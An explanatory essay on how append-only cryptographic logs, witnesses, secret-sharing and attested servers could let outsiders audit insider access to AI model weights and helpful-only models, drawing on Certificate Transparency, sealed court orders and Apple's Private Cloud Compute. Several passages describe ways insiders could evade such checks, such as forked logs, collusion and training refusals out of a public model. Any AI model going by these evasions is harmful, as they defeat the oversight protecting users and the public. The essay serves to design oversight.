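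A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show the false certificate only to the victim. Each version would pass every test on its own, but readers could detect the deception by comparing the roots they had received. Laurie and colleagues describe methods for this as an active area of research, and say that users must meanwhile treat each log as a trusted third party. Many browsers lower the risk by requiring proof that at least two logs have recorded a certificate, but only five organisations own the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*.

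Another remedy is to have outside witnesses sign each root. A witness signs only after checking that the new root extends the last one it signed. A June 2026 post on the mailing list of Sigsum, which works on such logs, gives the example of the iPhone that the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock in the San Bernardino case. A phone in police custody cannot compare roots with other phones, so someone could show it a private version of the log that lists a special update. If the phone accepted only roots signed by several witnesses, it would reject the private version. An AI developer's witnesses could include a regulator, an evaluator and a rival company, since they would see only hashes.

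Public logs also need people to read them, as Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* points out. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certification authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. All twelve appeared in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm publicly until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

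Cloudflare operates logs and sells monitoring to others. It admits that its own system did not raise alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses, and that it had not turned on alerts for all its domain names because its filters could not handle the number of certificates issued for them. It also misjudged the first two reports that outsiders sent it. Fina said that the certificates were for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

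Publication therefore did not stop Fina from repeating the mistake eleven times. Once people noticed, they acted quickly. About nine hours after Cloudflare contacted Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, Microsoft replied that it was blocking the certificates.

Outsiders would find an AI developer's log harder to monitor than a certificate log, because they can read certificates but not commitments. Publishing the entries would reveal too much. Even Certificate Transparency reveals website names that owners may want kept private, as Laurie and colleagues warn. A developer could keep its entries secret and let an auditor choose at random which commitments to open. Because the list of commitments would already be public, the developer could not alter it before the audit or choose the sample itself.

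### Adding up sealed court orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, applied these tools to secret surveillance orders. In an American criminal investigation, a law enforcement agency gets an order from a federal judge and takes it to a company such as Google, which hands over a customer's data. The judge often seals the order so that the suspect does not learn of it. Judge Stephen Smith, whose criticisms inspired the work, had noticed that courts forget many sealed orders, which then stay secret permanently.

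In the design, the judge posts a commitment to each order on a public append-only ledger, along with the date the seal expires. After that date, anyone can ask the court to open the commitment and can confirm that the order is the one the judge signed.

The agency then posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, together with a zero-knowledge argument, a calculation that convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the request names the same email address as the judge's order. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders. The company posts similar evidence about the data it delivers.

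Frankle and colleagues assume that agencies and companies may cheat. Under their system, the prosecutor who used a forged order to wiretap her boyfriend could not have produced a valid cryptographic argument, because no judge's commitment would have matched the order. Any reader could have seen that the argument was missing or invalid.

An AI developer could use the same technique to support its access statistics by committing to its 63 sessions and their reviews, then proving that 57 of the records include a review within seven days, without opening any of them. The software that Frankle and colleagues used can in principle handle arbitrary statements, but they tested only simpler ones, such as whether two commitments hide the same text. Each argument was 287 bytes long, not counting the commitments it referred to. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking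 it took at most about a third of a second.

The courts could also compute joint totals without pooling their records. Suppose three judges have issued 4, 0 and 7 orders for data from Google. Each judge splits her number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of three appeal courts.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 4 orders | 19 | −23 | 8 | 4 |
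| Judge with 0 orders | −5 | 12 | −7 | 0 |
| Judge with 7 orders | 30 | −14 | −9 | 7 |
| Total | 44 | −25 | −8 | 11 |

Each court adds up its own column, and the three totals sum to 11. Court 1 has seen only 19, −5 and 30, from which it can learn nothing about any judge. The full design has twelve appeal courts, and the judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one court's server is uncompromised. With more complicated calculations, the courts can also answer questions such as how many judges issued more than ten orders.

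The prototype added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges, roughly the size of the federal judiciary, in under 20 seconds. Without appeal courts as intermediaries, a sum for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the largest tests, which had nearly 250 judges. All of these times are short enough for a report published once or twice a year. But the judges were programs on a single computer, using random numbers, so the tests did not show whether real courts would use the system or enter every order.

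Rival AI developers could use the same arithmetic to publish a joint total of their insider incidents, which would address the fear of reputational damage that Charnock and colleagues describe. Readers would learn the size of the problem across the industry, but not which company to question. The total would be only as accurate as the figure each company submitted. Frankle and colleagues trust the courts to follow the rules, but there is no equivalent trusted party when a developer reports on its own staff.

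Others have proposed similar logs. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park had earlier studied how governments could account for laws they keep secret. In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, Kleppmann (2021) suggested giving messaging companies an official way to intercept messages, provided they record every law enforcement order in a public log. He wanted this system to replace tools that offer no accountability and to make undetected mass surveillance impossible.

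### An intact log and a complete one

A Merkle tree, like any append-only log, cannot prove that it includes every event, and it would have missed the FBI's searches through the unrecorded filter. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the match between logged and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone".

Cryptographic logs of court-ordered surveillance rely partly on incentives. The agency and the company can each see what the other does, so if one leaves something out, the other can report it to the judge. If they collude, they can post nothing, and the last safeguard is a judge who asks for the paperwork when the data is used as evidence in court. These safeguards are much weaker at an AI developer, because engineers and log administrators have the same employer, and a thief will not present stolen weights in court.

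Certificate Transparency handles this problem better. Browsers that require proof of logging reject any certificate without it, so an authority has little to gain by skipping the logs. But most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require this proof, so Fina could have left its twelve certificates out of the logs, and Cloudflare calls their detection lucky. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new type of certificate with public logging built in.

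A locked file can have the same protection if its key works only after someone has made a log entry. Ryan (2017) describes a protocol for this in *Making Decryption Accountable*. In a talk published as *Making decryption accountable (Transcript of discussion)*, he introduced it with a story from his teenage years. When he went out for the evening, he left his plans at home in a sealed envelope. His parents could open it if he failed to return, but if he came back on time he could see whether they had opened it.

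Ryan's version of the envelope is a trusted hardware device. In a typical arrangement, a tamper-resistant chip holds the decryption key and never reveals it. An engineer who wants to unlock a file adds a request to the log. He then gives the chip a proof that the log includes his request, and another that the log extends the version the chip last checked. The chip stores the new root and decrypts the file only if both proofs are valid. He could try to give the chip a private copy of the log, but the chip could require witnesses' signatures, like the isolated iPhone.

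The technique is fast. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Ryan co-wrote, reports that with 300,000 log entries, decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds and identifying someone who has abused the key takes at most 69 milliseconds. The scheme is designed to detect misconduct with "non-negligible probability", not with certainty. *DECIM* (Yu, Ryan and Cremers, 2017) applies a similar idea to messaging. Anyone who uses a device's key must add an entry to an append-only log, which the device's owner can check for uses she did not make.

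Splitting the key among several people is another way to prevent unrecorded access. A developer could divide a key into five shares so that any three can unlock the weights and any two reveal nothing. An engineer with one share would need two other key-holders to copy the weights, and each of them could keep a separate record. If one key-holder worked for an outside organisation, her record would provide a second count, but it would miss copies that three insiders unlocked without her. Requiring her share for every use would fix this, but the company could not reach its own weights when she was unavailable. The key-holders must also be people whom the chief executive cannot order to unlock the weights.

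### Servers that nobody can log in to

Apple went further with a service that runs AI models for iPhone, iPad and Mac users. It tried to eliminate privileged access to their data instead of recording it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why. During an outage, administrators at an ordinary cloud service can log in remotely with break-glass access, and Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to enforce limits on that access while it is in use. An administrator making a backup could copy users' data by accident, and a criminal with stolen credentials could do so deliberately.

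Apple's servers therefore have no remote login or debugging tools, so staff cannot log in to see what a user was asking, even when a server fails. The servers also have no general-purpose logging system, and staff receive only a fixed set of measurements that Apple has approved in advance. This makes repairs somewhat less convenient, but Apple has no emergency sessions on these machines to count.

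Users' devices enforce the arrangement through attestation, in which a chip inside the server hashes the running software and signs the result. Apple publishes the hash of each approved version in an append-only log. A user's phone encrypts its request so that only servers running a listed version can read it. If someone secretly installed a version with a login tool, its hash would not match any in the log and the phone would send nothing. xAI did not offer this kind of proof with its published prompts.

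Apple promises to publish its Private Cloud Compute software within 90 days of logging the software's hash. Outside researchers can then check the software against the hash, search it for hidden login tools and run a version of it on their own Macs. On 24 October 2024, Apple announced that outside auditors and some researchers had already had early access, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes rewards for finding flaws and lists the parts whose source code is public, including the component that checks a server's attestation and the filter that limits which records can leave a server.

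Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, judged Apple's design "far better than many other existing designs" but also found flaws. Trail of Bits researchers have shown that an attacker can swap a model's weights as the model loads. Apple says it protects its model files against tampering in the same way as its code.

Researchers have to take the hardware on trust. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an observer from outside the company monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Nobody can repeat these checks over the internet. Apple also makes the chip that signs the attestation, issues the chip's certificate, and writes the phone software that checks both. But for web certificates, the browser that rejects an unlogged certificate usually comes from a different organisation than the authority that issued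 it.

Some privileged access also remains with the people who approve new software. If they added a login tool to the next version and logged that version properly, phones would accept it, because the log records versions regardless of what they contain. Researchers would probably find the tool, but perhaps not for 90 days. The log at least gives outsiders a complete list of the versions that phones will accept, and so a count of how often insiders have changed the software.

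### Model weights and helpful-only models

AI developers could adapt most of this for the machines that serve finished models. A developer would keep the weights encrypted, and a chip would release the key only to a server running listed software, and only after someone had added a log entry. Engineers could then move a model from the training machines to the serving machines without any engineer holding a readable copy. Fewer people than the 41 in the specimen report would be able to copy the weights, and outsiders could check how many times staff had loaded them.

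A helpful-only model could have the same lock, but a log entry for loading it would reveal little, because the model could then be used for thousands of conversations, including an employee's attempt to break into a neighbour's email. So the server's software would have to record each user's session before accepting a prompt. It could store the prompts as commitments, which would keep biosecurity tests secret and still let an auditor open a random sample.

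Apple's defence against physical attacks would not help protect model weights. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break into one server, so it lets each server decrypt only a small share of users' requests and prevents an attacker from steering a particular person's request to the server he controls. But every group of machines that serves a model needs the whole model, so a thief who broke into one group could get all of it. Once he had a readable copy, he could use it anywhere without creating another log entry.

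This arrangement works much less well for researchers. Apple can list each version of its software because the servers do one fixed job. Researchers who retrain models daily change their code constantly and need the debugging tools that Apple removed. A developer could log a commitment to the code for every training run and have an auditor open some of these commitments. But the log might grow by hundreds of entries a day, and Cloudflare could not keep up with the log entries for its own names.

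Researchers with permission to retrain the public model can also get around the access restrictions on the helpful-only model by training the refusals out of the public one. The log would record this as just another training run. A developer could make misuse harder by encrypting the model produced by every run, so that researchers could use it only on machines that record each session. Some researchers would object that this slowed their work, and a company under competitive pressure might agree.

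The people who control the hardware are harder still to constrain. An attestation is only a signature by a chip, so anyone who can certify chips can certify a fake one. If an AI developer buys chips from one company and rents space from another, each of the three controls only part of the system. But a developer that designs its own chips and runs its own data centres would be in Apple's position, but without users' phones to enforce the rules on model weights. The developer's own machines would control the release of the key, and its executives could have those machines replaced.

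If an executive is allowed to approve his own use of an unrestricted model, his use will leave a valid entry in the log, and outsiders will see only one more commitment in the list. Outside witnesses prevent him from removing the entry. If he orders the company to stop using the log, the witnesses will stop receiving new roots and can ask why, but they cannot make him start again.

Someone also has to decide whether an entry is true. If the engineer gives "testing the backup" as his reason on the Sunday night, the tree will preserve those words whether or not they are true.
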